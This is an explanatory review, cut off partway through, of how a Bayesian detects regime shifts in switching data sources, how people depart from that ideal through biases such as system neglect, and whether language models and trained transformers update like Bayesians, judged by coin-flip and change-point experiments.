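# Do language models update like Bayesians when the source of their data can switch?

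## How a Bayesian updates when the source of the data can switch

Regime-shift detection is the problem of judging from noisy data whether the process that produces the data has changed. For example, as a drill digs a well, instruments measure the nuclear magnetic response of the surrounding rock. Within one layer, the readings scatter around a steady average. If four or five readings in a row are high, they may be ordinary scatter, or the drill may have entered a new layer, in which case the old average no longer helps predict later readings.

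Seeing a shift that isn't there can be expensive, and so can missing a real one. Massey and Wu (2005) give two business examples in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, but warn against reading too much into either. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese semiconductor makers move resources to an X-ray-based method, mistook this for a fundamental shift in the industry, and moved its own resources too. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the surge in mountain bikes as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market.

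Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face the same problem. A user may paste in two years of sales figures, or an automated agent may read a long server log, and the model has to judge whether the latest entries mark a change. It does this by in-context inference, which means drawing conclusions from evidence in the prompt without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). Researchers disagree about how models do this. Some think models update correctly but start from poor assumptions, others that they stick to the old pattern for too long, and others that they give the latest evidence too much weight. All three groups compare models with the correct answer, which comes from Bayes' rule.

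The data-generating process is the mechanism, usually hidden, that produces the observations. A regime is a stretch of time in which that process stays the same, and in a switching task the regime can change while the observations arrive. The switch rate, q, is the probability that the regime changes before the next observation; other papers call it the transition probability or the hazard rate. Diagnosticity, d, measures how strongly one observation favours one regime over the other. The prior is the probability that someone holds before an observation, and the posterior is the probability they hold after it.

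### Bayes' rule and the two-step update

Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior. It is simplest in odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so that 0.75 is the same as 3 to 1:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, a red urn holds 60 red balls and 40 blue, and a blue urn holds 40 red and 60 blue. Someone tosses a coin to pick an urn, then draws balls from it, putting each one back. Every blue ball multiplies the odds of the blue urn by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every red ball divides them by 1.5. This ratio of 1.5 is the diagnosticity. Five blue balls and two red ones give odds of 1.5³, about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.77. The odds here depend only on how many more blue balls than red were drawn, so the order of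 the draws doesn't matter.

The order of the balls matters once the urn can change. In the version that Massey and Wu use, every series begins with the red urn. Before each draw, including the first, the process switches to the blue urn with probability q, and after a switch it stays with the blue urn until the series ends. The observer knows q and d and sees the balls, but never sees the urn. Let p be the probability that the switch has already happened. A Bayesian updates p in two steps for each new ball.

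1. **Drift.** Before looking at the ball, allow for the chance that the process has just switched. The part of the belief that was still on the red urn, 1 − p, loses a share q to the blue urn, so p becomes p + q(1 − p).
2. **Evidence.** Convert the new p to odds, then multiply by d if the ball is blue or divide by d if it is red.

The drift step applies even when there is no evidence. After t unobserved draws, the probability of a switch is 1 − (1 − q)^t. After ten draws, this probability is 0.18 if q = 0.02 and 0.89 if q = 0.20.

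An observer who is certain that the source is the red urn starts at p = 0. With urns split 90/10 and q = 0.20, the possibility of a switch before the first ball raises p to 0.20, which is odds of 0.25. A blue ball multiplies the odds by 9, giving 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. The possibility of a switch before the second ball raises p to 0.75, which is odds of about 3.06. If that ball is also blue, the odds become 27.6 and the probability 0.97. With 60/40 urns and q = 0.02, p rises only to 0.02 before the first ball, 0.03 after it, and 0.07 after the second. In this case, the observer needs seven blue balls in a row before a switch becomes more likely than not.

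| Urns | Switch rate q | After one blue ball | After two blue balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 (d = 9) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 90/10 (d = 9) | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 60/40 (d = 1.5) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 60/40 (d = 1.5) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The evidence is the same in all four rows, but the answers range from 0.07 to 0.97 because the system's two parameters differ between rows. An observer who ignored either parameter would get at least one row badly wrong.

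The order of the observations also matters. With 60/40 urns and q = 0.05, the probability of a switch is 0.41 after three red balls followed by three blue ones, but 0.18 after three blue balls followed by three red ones. A Bayesian in a switching task therefore gives recent evidence more weight than old evidence. A model that leans towards the latest observations is not necessarily making a mistake.

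Many real sources can also switch back. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derive the update for a source that switches between two states with the same probability q in either direction at every step. Only the drift step changes, with p becoming p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which now pulls the belief towards 0.5. If q is zero, the observer adds up all the evidence. If q is 0.5, only the latest observation counts. In between, drift keeps the prior for the next observation from exceeding 1 − q. An observer who has seen a thousand red balls at q = 0.02 still gives the red urn a probability of at most 0.98 before the next draw, or odds of 49 to 1.

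How much of the past to discard also depends on how sure the observer already is. Glaze and colleagues show that near even odds, drift shrinks the log odds by a constant fraction, 2q. At high certainty, the ceiling on the log odds mainly determines how much is discarded. Forgetting at a fixed rate, a common shortcut, approximates this behaviour near even odds but leaves out the ceiling.

### Why assuming a fixed source makes a Bayesian slow

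An observer who assumes that the source never switches sets q to zero and skips the drift step. In the version that starts from certainty in the red urn, the odds on the blue urn then begin at zero, and no number of blue balls can change them. Suppose instead that the observer starts at even odds between the 90/10 urns. Twenty draws from the red urn will typically give 18 red balls and 2 blue, and the surplus of 16 puts the odds on the red urn at 9¹⁶ to 1, or close to two quadrillion to 1. If the source then switches to the blue urn, it will typically take another twenty draws to bring the odds back to even. If the source had stayed on the red urn for two hundred draws, the recovery would take about two hundred more.

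*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) gives the general reason. The posterior at the moment of the switch serves as the prior for everything after it, and by then its odds are extreme. Each new observation moves the log odds by an average amount that depends on how different the two regimes are, so the longer the first regime lasted, the more observations the Bayesian needs to reverse its belief. In the paper's setting, investors bet repeatedly on uncertain outcomes. A single switch can make the Bayesian's losses, measured against an investor who knew the regimes in advance, grow in proportion to the length of the game.

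The observer in this case applies Bayes' rule correctly at every draw, but would seem to be clinging to an outdated belief to an outsider who knew about the switch. By comparison, the observer who allows for two-way switching at q = 0.02 enters the new regime with odds of 49 to 1 on the red urn and thinks the blue urn more likely after two blue balls.

Easley and colleagues also propose a fix that doesn't require a switch rate. After the ordinary Bayesian update at each step t, the investor adds 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis and rescales the weights. This keeps every hypothesis's weight high enough to recover. Losses grow only logarithmically with time if the number of switches is fixed, and they stay bounded if there are no switches.

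### The change-point filter

Urn problems are unusually simple because the observer knows what both regimes look like. A driller, by contrast, does not know the average reading of the next layer of rock. Adams and MacKay (2007) solve this harder problem in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* with a method that tracks the probability of every possible time of the last switch.

In the two-urn example, with 90/10 urns, q = 0.20 and two blue balls, there are three possible histories: the process switched before the first ball, before the second, or not at all. Multiplying the chance of each history by the chance of drawing two blue balls under it gives 0.162, 0.0144 and 0.0064, or 88.6%, 7.9% and 3.5% of the total. The two histories with a switch add up to 96.5%, the same as the two-step update gave.

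Adams and MacKay apply the same bookkeeping to what they call the run length, the number of observations since the last switch. For each possible run length the filter holds a separate estimate of the current regime, built only from the observations inside that run. When a new reading arrives, the calculation goes as follows:

- Score each run length by the probability that its own estimate gave to the new reading.
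- Multiply each score by 1 − q and move it up by one, for the case in which the regime continues.
- Collect the remaining share q of every score and put it on run length zero, for the case in which the regime has just ended.
- Rescale the results so that they add up to one.

The forecast for the next reading is an average of the forecasts from all possible run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. As long as the regime holds, long runs predict well and keep most of the weight. After a switch they predict badly, and within a few observations most of the weight moves to a short run that contains only new data. The old data lose their influence without a separate step to detect the switch. If an odd reading is only a single outlier, the normal readings that follow move the weight back to the long runs.

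Adams and MacKay ran the filter on 4,050 readings from a well, assuming one change per 250 readings on average. The estimated run length fell to zero at points that closely matched the abrupt jumps in the data. The forecasts also became less certain just after each jump, as they should with so few readings from the new layer. They applied the same method to the daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, where volatility changed, and to the dates of British coal-mine disasters between 1851 and 1962, where the accident rate changed.

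The filter needs more memory over time because it has to store one more hypothesis with every observation, as *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) points out. The same paper credits Fearnhead and Liu with deriving the filter independently in 2007. Adams and MacKay limit the memory needed by dropping run lengths whose probability has become negligible. The filter also needs a switch rate. The user supplied the figure of 250 readings, and a different figure would have made the filter quicker or slower to infer a change.

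### Three different errors

Underreaction means revising a belief by less than Bayes' rule requires from the same prior, and overreaction means revising it by more. For example, with 90/10 urns and q = 0.20, someone might answer 0.30 after the first blue ball and 0.80 after the second, when the correct answers are 0.69 and 0.97. The person's second revision, 0.50, is larger than the Bayesian's 0.27. But starting from the person's own 0.30, Bayes' rule requires 0.88, so the person has underreacted to the second ball as well. Massey and Wu measure reactions this way, taking each person's last answer as the new prior, so that an early mistake does not count again at every later step.

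Three biases can produce such errors, and each enters the calculation at a different place.

Conservatism is a general tendency to move beliefs less than the evidence warrants. One way to model it is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power below 1. With a power of one half, a blue ball from 90/10 urns counts as 3 to 1 evidence instead of 9 to 1, and the first answer at q = 0.20 falls from 0.69 to 0.43.

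Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something was before the new evidence. Here, the power below 1 applies to the prior odds. With 60/40 urns and q = 0.02, the odds after the first drift step are 1 to 49. A power of one half turns them into 1 to 7, so a single blue ball gives an answer of 0.18 instead of the correct 0.03, which overstates the chance of a switch. But if the prior favours a switch, neglecting it lowers the answer. With 90/10 urns and q = 0.20, making the same error only at the second ball gives 0.94 instead of 0.97. One person can also show both biases at once, because both powers can be below 1.

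Massey and Wu introduced the term "system neglect" to explain how people judge these urns: they react to the signal but adjust too little for diagnosticity and switch rate. In the extreme case, the observer treats every environment alike. An observer who always assumes that d is 3 and q is 0.05 would answer 0.14 after the first blue ball and 0.40 after the second in every row of the table above. Those answers are far too low for 90/10 urns with frequent switches and far too high for 60/40 urns with rare ones. System neglect can therefore cause underreaction in one setting and overreaction in another, which conservatism with one fixed power cannot do.

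*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) describes system neglect using "effective" parameters, the values that a person's answers imply. For example, someone may answer as if a switch rate of 0.01 were 0.04, or as if a blue ball's likelihood ratio were 2.25 instead of 1.5. Under system neglect, the effective values vary less across environments than the true values do. A test in only one environment cannot reveal this, because system neglect there looks the same as plain underreaction or overreaction.

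### Bayesian relative to which source?

Each of these diagnoses, like any judgment that an answer is not Bayesian, depends on an assumed model of the source, including its switch rate and diagnosticity. An answer of 0.90 after one blue ball from 90/10 urns is exactly right for an observer who believes that a coin toss picked the urn and that it never changes, but it is an overreaction for one who knows that the series began with the red urn and that q is 0.20.

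Updating correctly offers little protection if the assumed source is wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models (2014)* discusses a Bayesian who considers only two hypotheses, that an event has probability 0.2 or that it has probability 0.8, when neither is true. If the event is heads on a fair coin, the true probability is 0.5 and both hypotheses are equally bad. Yet 55 heads in a hundred tosses, which is nothing unusual, would leave this Bayesian with odds of about a million to one in favour of 0.8.

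This leaves two ways to find out whether a wrong answer from a person or language model comes from the calculation or from the assumptions behind it. One is to state the parameters, as Massey and Wu did when they kept q and the contents of both urns on the screen throughout each series. The other is to infer the assumptions from the answers, as Glaze and colleagues did when they never told subjects the switch rate and estimated from each subject's choices the rate that the subject appeared to be using. A user who pastes sales figures into a prompt usually states neither parameter, so the model has to assume both. Two models that give very different probabilities for the same figures may therefore each be applying Bayes' rule correctly to a different assumed source.

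## How people depart from the Bayesian answer

Around 1970, psychologists had evidence of two opposite errors in how people learn from data. Ward Edwards showed people long series of random draws and found that they updated their beliefs too slowly, which he called conservatism. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked researchers how likely an experimental result was to replicate, and found that even those with statistical training trusted small samples far too much. Later studies replicated both findings.

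Tversky and Dale Griffin argued in 1992 that both faults arise because people respond mainly to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, rather than to its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength and the credibility of the writer is weight. People therefore become overconfident when the evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is plentiful but unremarkable. Edwards's subjects saw large samples that leaned only moderately one way, while the researchers in the other study were judging fairly strong effects in small samples.

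### Strength and weight in coin experiments

Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports the experiments behind this argument. In one, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing which side. They saw the results of some spins and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. As with the 60/40 urns, only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen both have a surplus of three, so the correct answer to both is 0.77. The students' median answer was 0.85 for three out of three and about 0.60 for ten out of seventeen. With a surplus of five, the correct answer is 0.88, and the medians were 0.93 for five heads out of five and 0.60 for nineteen out of thirty-three.

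Two further experiments varied the base rate and the difference between the hypotheses, which are closely related to the switch rate and diagnosticity, respectively. In the first, 40 students saw seven heads in ten spins and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. The correct answer was 0.36 if one coin in ten of that type favoured heads, and 0.98 if nine in ten did. The median answers were 0.60 and 0.85, much too close together. In the second, 50 students saw nine heads in twelve spins and judged how likely it was that the coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct answer was 0.72 and the median was 0.75. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads 25% of the time, the correct answer rose above 0.99, but the median rose only to 0.80.

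None of these coins could change during the experiment, but Massey and Wu applied the idea to sources that can. In their version, the sequence of red and blue balls is the strength of the evidence, and diagnosticity and switch rate determine its weight. They reasoned that people attend to the balls because they are in the foreground, while the parameters are in the background and may be unknown in real life. They therefore expected system neglect to cause overreaction mainly when signals are noisy and the source is stable, and underreaction mainly when signals are precise and the source is unstable.

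### The urn experiment

For their first study, Massey and Wu recruited 40 people at the University of Chicago who were comfortable with probability; the median subject had taken three university courses in mathematics or statistics. They crossed three levels of diagnosticity (1.5, 3 and 9, from urns split 60/40, 75/25 and 90/10) with four switch rates (0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20), for a total of twelve conditions. Each subject worked through 18 series of ten balls. After each ball, subjects entered their estimate of the probability that the source had switched, with the parameters still displayed. After each series, they learned whether and when the source had switched.

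Subjects earned up to ten cents per answer, depending on its accuracy, and could lose as much for a confident answer that turned out wrong. They made $11.62 on average, while a Bayesian would have made $14.23.

The change in subjects' answers after they saw a blue ball tests the hypothesis. In the most precise and unstable condition, with 90/10 urns and a switch rate of 0.20, the median change was 0.116, while Bayes' rule gives 0.231 when applied to the subjects' own previous answers. In the noisiest and most stable condition, with 60/40 urns and a switch rate of 0.02, the median change was 0.022, compared with 0.056 under Bayes' rule. Subjects underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, including these two.

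The system-neglect hypothesis predicts how underreaction and overreaction vary across conditions, not their overall level. A person could underreact in every condition, which may look like plain conservatism, and still fit the hypothesis as long as the underreaction was worst where signals were precise and switches frequent. The variation was in the predicted direction in 37 of 48 comparisons between conditions. Massey and Wu attribute some of the exceptions to chance, since they generated the series at random and had only five for each condition.

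Whether the two extreme conditions support system neglect depends on how the shortfall is measured. Subjects fell short of the required change by 0.115 in the precise, unstable condition and by only 0.034 in the noisy, stable one, as the hypothesis predicts. But they made 50% of the required change in the first condition and 39% in the second, which is the opposite of the predicted pattern. We can't tell from the raw changes which measure is right, so the case for system neglect rests on a fitted model.

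### Fitted sensitivities

In the model, people do the Bayesian calculation but can distort its two inputs, replacing the switch rate q with αq and the diagnosticity d with d^β. A Bayesian has α = 1 and β = 1 in every condition. Plain conservatism would make β less than 1 and equal across conditions. Under system neglect, both α and β fall as the true values of q and d rise.

Massey and Wu estimated a separate α for each switch rate and a separate β for each level of diagnosticity. The table shows these sensitivities, the effective values they imply, and the sensitivities of someone who completely ignored switch rate and diagnosticity. Complete neglect determines only the ratios between sensitivities, so the last column starts with the same value as the fitted column.

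| True parameter | Fitted sensitivity | Effective parameter | Sensitivity under complete neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.02 | α = 1.69 | 0.034 | 1.69 |
| q = 0.05 | α = 1.16 | 0.058 | 0.68 |
| q = 0.10 | α = 0.71 | 0.071 | 0.34 |
| q = 0.20 | α = 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| d = 1.5 | β = 1.78 | 2.1 | 1.78 |
| d = 3 | β = 0.95 | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| d = 9 | β = 0.78 | 5.6 | 0.33 |

Subjects answered as if the switch rate varied threefold, when it actually varied tenfold, and as if diagnosticity varied less than threefold, when it actually varied sixfold. All nine possible comparisons between the α values and between the β values went in the predicted direction and were statistically significant. Massey and Wu describe the estimates as much closer to complete neglect than to Bayesian updating. The effective values suggest milder neglect, since subjects kept about half of the true variation in each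 parameter on a logarithmic scale.

Averaging across conditions can hide the bias. With one α and one β for all conditions, the estimates were 0.71 and 0.99, which would suggest that people underrate the chance of a switch but weigh each ball almost perfectly. This model explained 86% of the variation in the median answers, hardly more than the 84% explained by the Bayesian model, which has no fitted parameters. Letting α and β vary across conditions raised the figure to 95%.

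In the noisy, stable condition, the fitted values are well above 1, which implies overreaction, yet the median change there showed underreaction. The model fits the level of every answer, whereas the median change measures one step at a time and takes the subject's last answer as given, so whether people "overreact" in a particular condition can depend on the measure.

### Response error and a prediction task

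Random error in the answers could produce some of this pattern. If the correct answer is close to 1, there is little room to err upwards, so careless subjects will seem to underreact where the evidence is strongest. Massey and Wu's second study removes this possibility by holding the correct answer constant. They built six-ball series for nine combinations of parameters so that the Bayesian answer after the last ball was always close to 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones give 0.41 with 60/40 urns and a switch rate of 0.05. With 80/20 urns and a switch rate of 0.15, the order red, red, blue, red, blue, red gives almost exactly the same answer.

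The 32 students in this study answered too high when the balls suggested a switch and the parameters did not, and too low when the parameters suggested a switch and the balls did not. This pattern appeared in 23 of 27 comparisons, and 29 of the 32 students showed it in most of theirs. Error alone would have produced similar answers in all nine combinations. The series were hand-picked, which made them less typical of their urns than random ones, so subjects might have stopped believing the stated parameters. Massey and Wu think this unlikely, because subjects would have had to be sensitive to the very parameters they seem to neglect.

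In a third study, fifty students predicted the colour of each ball instead of estimating probabilities, and earned nine cents per correct guess. They changed their prediction 42% more often than a Bayesian would have, so on average they overreacted. But the differences between conditions followed the same pattern as before. In every condition, a Bayesian starts to predict blue once the probability of a switch to the blue urn passes 0.5. Students first predicted blue when that probability was, on average, about 0.90 in the most precise and unstable condition and about 0.11 in the noisiest and most stable one. Average levels alone would have shown only underreaction in the first experiment and overreaction in the third.

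### Two insensitivities in the brain

Wang and colleagues repeated the urn task with 30 people in a brain scanner, using switch rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. System neglect was stronger than in the 2005 study. Average α fell from 3.69 at the lowest switch rate to 1.04 and then 0.65 at the higher rates, so people responded as if the tenfold range of switch rates were less than twofold. Average β fell from 1.69 at the lowest diagnosticity to 0.77 and then 0.57 at the higher levels, so they responded as if the sixfold range of diagnosticity were 1.8-fold.

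People who distorted one switch rate tended to distort the others in the same direction, and the same was true across levels of diagnosticity. But distortion of the switch rate did not predict distortion of diagnosticity. The brain scans showed a similar separation. In a network of frontal and parietal regions, activity tracked how sensitive each person was to diagnosticity, but only when a blue ball appeared. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, activity tracked sensitivity to the switch rate after balls of either colour. Activity there also tracked people's stated probability of a switch, but not in a control experiment where the urn never changed.

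These results suggest that "system neglect" covers two separate insensitivities. They do not show what causes either one, because a brain region can reflect how sensitive a person is to a number regardless of the cause.

### A pull towards the average

A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper, in comments published with it, interprets the same numbers differently. Subjects treated switch rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 roughly as 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07, so the low and high rates both moved towards 0.05, which is about the average across the experiment. People who saw many conditions may have come to expect a typical switch rate and blended it with the stated one. On this reading, they do use the stated rate, and are not so focused on the balls that they neglect the parameters.

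The reviewer adds that some subjects may have ignored the numbers, some may have moved their answers towards 50%, and some may have discounted extreme values. People are also known to reason badly with numerical probabilities.

In reply, Wang and colleagues point to the 2005 study, which used median answers and matched series to rule out regression to the mean. The matched series are evidence against the idea that people move their answers towards 50%, because answers that are all close to 50% can't move much closer. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people move the parameters towards an average. Each student saw all nine combinations of switch rate and diagnosticity, and a student who moved every value of each towards its average would have produced the same gradient.

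The reviewer suggests that comparing experiments with different averages would be a better test. Li, Massey and Wu had already run a similar test in *Learning to detect change* (2025). They assigned each of 240 students to one of the twelve original conditions and kept them there for 20 series. For these students the average of the experiment was the true value, so a pull towards it would not have distorted their answers. System neglect still appeared in 43 of 48 comparisons between conditions, though it was somewhat weaker than in 2005. A pull towards the average may therefore explain part of the original effect but cannot explain all of it.

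Practice did not remove the bias either. Students learned after every series when the switch had occurred, yet in the last four series 40 of the 48 comparisons still went in the predicted direction. The limited improvement came mostly with 90/10 urns. Li and colleagues propose a simple rule that could explain the bias, in which people raise the probability by a fixed amount after each blue ball and adjust it by another fixed amount after each red one. Within any one condition, this rule can come close to the Bayesian answer. But the best step after a blue ball is 0.05 with 60/40 urns and a switch rate of 0.02, and 0.58 with 90/10 urns and a switch rate of 0.20. Someone who used a step of 0.25 in both conditions would overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

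People could also bring their expectation of a typical signal with them from outside the laboratory. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, start from the idea that people usually know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs but are unsure how far. A sensible person then shrinks a rough estimate of the news's strength towards an intermediate value, and so overreacts to weak signals and underreacts to strong ones. In their first experiment, 500 people saw one card and judged which of two decks it came from. They underreacted to strong signals, as in most earlier work, but treated very weak ones as about twice as strong as they were. Earlier single-signal experiments had never used decks or urns more evenly mixed than 60/40, which helps explain why conservatism had looked so general.

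The effect was larger in people who said they were less certain of their answers, as the shrinking account predicts. It also appeared in basketball fans who were given no probabilities. They overreacted to a basket early in a game and underreacted to one near the end, when it matters more. The numerical format is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) develop a related model in which people start with an expectation from experience and adjust it only partly for each feature of the problem, depending on how much attention that feature gets. Such an expectation would persist in Li and colleagues' design. In the model, insensitivity to a single feature produces the usual gradient of overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones, but insensitivity to several features at once can produce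 overreaction to both.

The present evidence establishes the gradient but not its cause. "System neglect" is best read as a description of answers that vary too little between environments, because either inattention to the parameters or reasonable caution about what they mean would produce such answers.

### Sudden jumps and slow drift

People are sensitive to some properties of the source. In two other experiments, each with 30 participants, people watched beams shoot out from the centre of a circle and placed a paddle where they expected the next one to land. In the first experiment, the average direction stayed the same for a while and then jumped. In the second, it drifted a little on every trial. The instructions explained the kind of change through a story about a distant star.

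A learner should respond differently to the same miss depending on whether the source jumps or drifts. If it jumps, a small miss is probably noise and a large one probably means that the old average is out of date, so a good learner ignores the small miss and corrects almost fully after the large one. If it drifts, even a moderate miss is somewhat informative, and the learner should correct by a steadier fraction. Participants did roughly this. The fraction by which they corrected rose steeply with the size of the miss when the source jumped, but stayed fairly level for all but very small misses when it drifted. A Bayesian model that assumed jumps matched all 30 participants in the first experiment better than one that assumed drift, but only three of the 30 in the second.

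Participants could also tell a jump from an increase in scatter, although both made the beams land further from the expected position. They could choose a wide paddle, which caught more beams but earned fewer points. They favoured it for about two trials after a jump and for nearly ten after an increase in scatter.

This is much closer to the Bayesian answer than the urn results, and differences between the tasks may explain why. Participants saw one kind of change throughout, received feedback after every beam, and never had to turn a stated percentage into another percentage. They needed to know what sort of source they faced, while the urn subjects had to decide how much a switch rate of 0.02 should count compared with one of 0.20. Participants still adjusted less than the Bayesian model did. In the experiment with jumps, they used the wide paddle on 18% of trials when scatter was low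 and 49% when it was high, while the model went from 12% to 63%.

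## The view that models update correctly from poor priors

The people who tracked the beams learned from instructions what kind of source they faced, but a language model usually has to infer this from the prompt. One view is that models do this much as a Bayesian would, and that their answers go wrong mainly because they start from poor assumptions, for example that coins favour heads or that sources rarely change. If so, errors should shrink as evidence builds up, and a model given the true switch rate and diagnosticity should answer well.

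This view can rest on three separate claims. The first is that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn to update correctly if trained on suitable data. The second is that models trained on ordinary text have already learned to do this. The third is that a model can work out the right answer when the prompt tells it to use Bayes' rule. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a user who pastes in sales figures without further instructions depends on what the model learned from ordinary text.

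### Inferring the source of a text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of documents. A network that can tell what kind of document it is reading will predict better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built a theory on this. They treat each document as the product of a hidden "concept" that governs how the text moves from one thing to the next. In biographies, for example, a name often leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. The network never sees the concept, so the best possible predictor has to infer it while reading:

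P(next word | text) = sum over concepts of P(next word | concept, text) × P(concept | text)

The last term is a posterior, so a network that predicted perfectly would make the same predictions as a Bayesian, even though nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into it.

Xie and colleagues studied why GPT-3, an early large model, could pick up a task from a few examples. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The prompt is unlike the training text, because real biographies don't jump from person to person. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still identifies the right concept (here, nationality) as examples accumulate, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the odd format obscures. They assumed that the concept had appeared in training and that the network had learned the training distribution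 exactly. They also trained small networks on artificial text generated from a mixture of hidden concepts. These networks learned from examples in the prompt, and the mixture was crucial to this.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this does not prove that arbitrary prompts in natural language trigger Bayesian inference. The theory also keeps the concept fixed throughout a document. A concept can include a rule for switching between hidden states, but that rule never changes. Whether and how readily a model allows for a switch should therefore depend on how often the sources in its training text switched. The web pages and books in that text were not chosen to match the switch rate of other data, such as sales figures, so the theory itself gives a reason to expect poor priors.

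### Transformers trained on switching sources

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested whether a real network can reach the Bayesian ideal. They trained a small transformer of 2.7 million parameters on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which the source moves at random between hidden states and each state produces the visible symbols with its own probabilities. Every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols, and opened with a header giving that model's probabilities, so the network could not succeed by memorising. On new sequences of the same length as in training, its predictions were almost exactly Bayesian. On average, shifting less than 2% of the probability from some outcomes to others would have made them match the Bayesian predictions.

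Agarwal and colleagues distinguish between accumulating evidence about a fixed source and carrying a belief forward as the source changes. These correspond to the evidence and drift steps of the two-urn update. LSTMs, an older type of network, learned to accumulate evidence but failed when the source could change, while transformers learned to do both. Success with a fixed coin therefore doesn't guarantee success at the drift step.

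That network received the probabilities in advance. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, set a harder problem, in which the network had to work out both when the change happened and what the new regime looked like. Each sequence contained 30 pairs of inputs and outputs. A linear rule with some noise linked them until the change point, when a new, unrelated rule took over. In training, the change came at a random position from 10 to 20, and in the tests it always came at position 12. The researchers trained versions of the network with four levels of information:

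- nothing about the change point
- the interval in which it would fall
- its exact position, given in advance
- its exact position, given only after the change

They compared these versions with two ideal methods. An "oracle" is given the change point and fits its rule only to data from the current regime. The other method isn't given the change point, so it averages over every possible position, much as Adams and MacKay's filter does.

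Before the change, the network that had its exact position in advance was the most accurate, because the others had to allow for an early switch. At the change, the errors of the other three rose to almost ten times their usual level. The network that got the position afterwards caught up after one step, while the two that never got it needed several more observations. The network that had only the interval closely tracked the averaging method, so it was about as slow as an ideal Bayesian with the same information, and the delay was not a failure to update. The network that had the position in advance closely matched the oracle.

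In another version, the new rule was almost the reverse of the old one. Discarding the old data would then waste information, because flipping the sign of the old rule gives nearly the new one. The network that was given the change point again came close to the ideal method. Dudley and colleagues found the same overall pattern when each observation depended on the one before it.

These experiments show that transformers can be trained to update correctly when a source switches. They also show that the networks' priors came from the training data. Every training sequence had exactly one change, always within the same 11 positions, and even the network that was given no information learned this interval. It did well because the test matched its training. The result does not show what a model has learned from ordinary text, where changes are irregular and nobody has fixed their frequency.

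Supplying the missing information also helped a forecasting model that Dudley and colleagues had not trained for the purpose. They gave TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, records of infectious diseases in Thailand around changes in government policy. Adding the distance in time to the policy change reduced errors by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. TabPFN is not a language model, but the view predicts this result if the main problem is a poor assumption about when changes happen.

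### Coins and pretrained models

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, give the most direct evidence that ordinary language models combine poor priors with sound updates. They studied small open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi, Mistral and OLMoE, and read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" from each model's output. With 50 different openings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", every model favoured heads. Adding a sentence that stated the coin's true bias had little effect on models that had not been instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions). They mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better.

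Actual flips in the prompt worked better than a description of the coin. As few as three flips made a clear difference. Predictions moved closer to the true bias as more were added, but they still didn't match it after 100.

A Bayesian with a poor prior would follow a similar path. We can think of the prior as imaginary flips added to the real ones. Suppose a model starts with seven imaginary heads and three imaginary tails, and the real coin lands heads 25% of the time. After one head in four flips, its estimate is 8/14, or 0.57. After 10 heads in 40 flips it is 0.34, and after 100 in 400 it is 0.26. The early estimates are far too high because of the prior, even though the model updates correctly on every flip.

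Gupta and colleagues then switched the source, drawing the first 50 flips from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from one that lands heads 25% of the time. An observer who counted all the flips equally would end up estimating the chance of heads at about 50%. The models adapted faster than that, so Gupta and colleagues fitted a discount factor, γ, which shrinks the old counts before each new flip. With γ = 1, the old counts keep their full weight. After many flips, the latest one has a weight of 1 − γ in the estimate.

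| Model | Fitted γ | Share of the estimate from the latest flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 53% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 69% |

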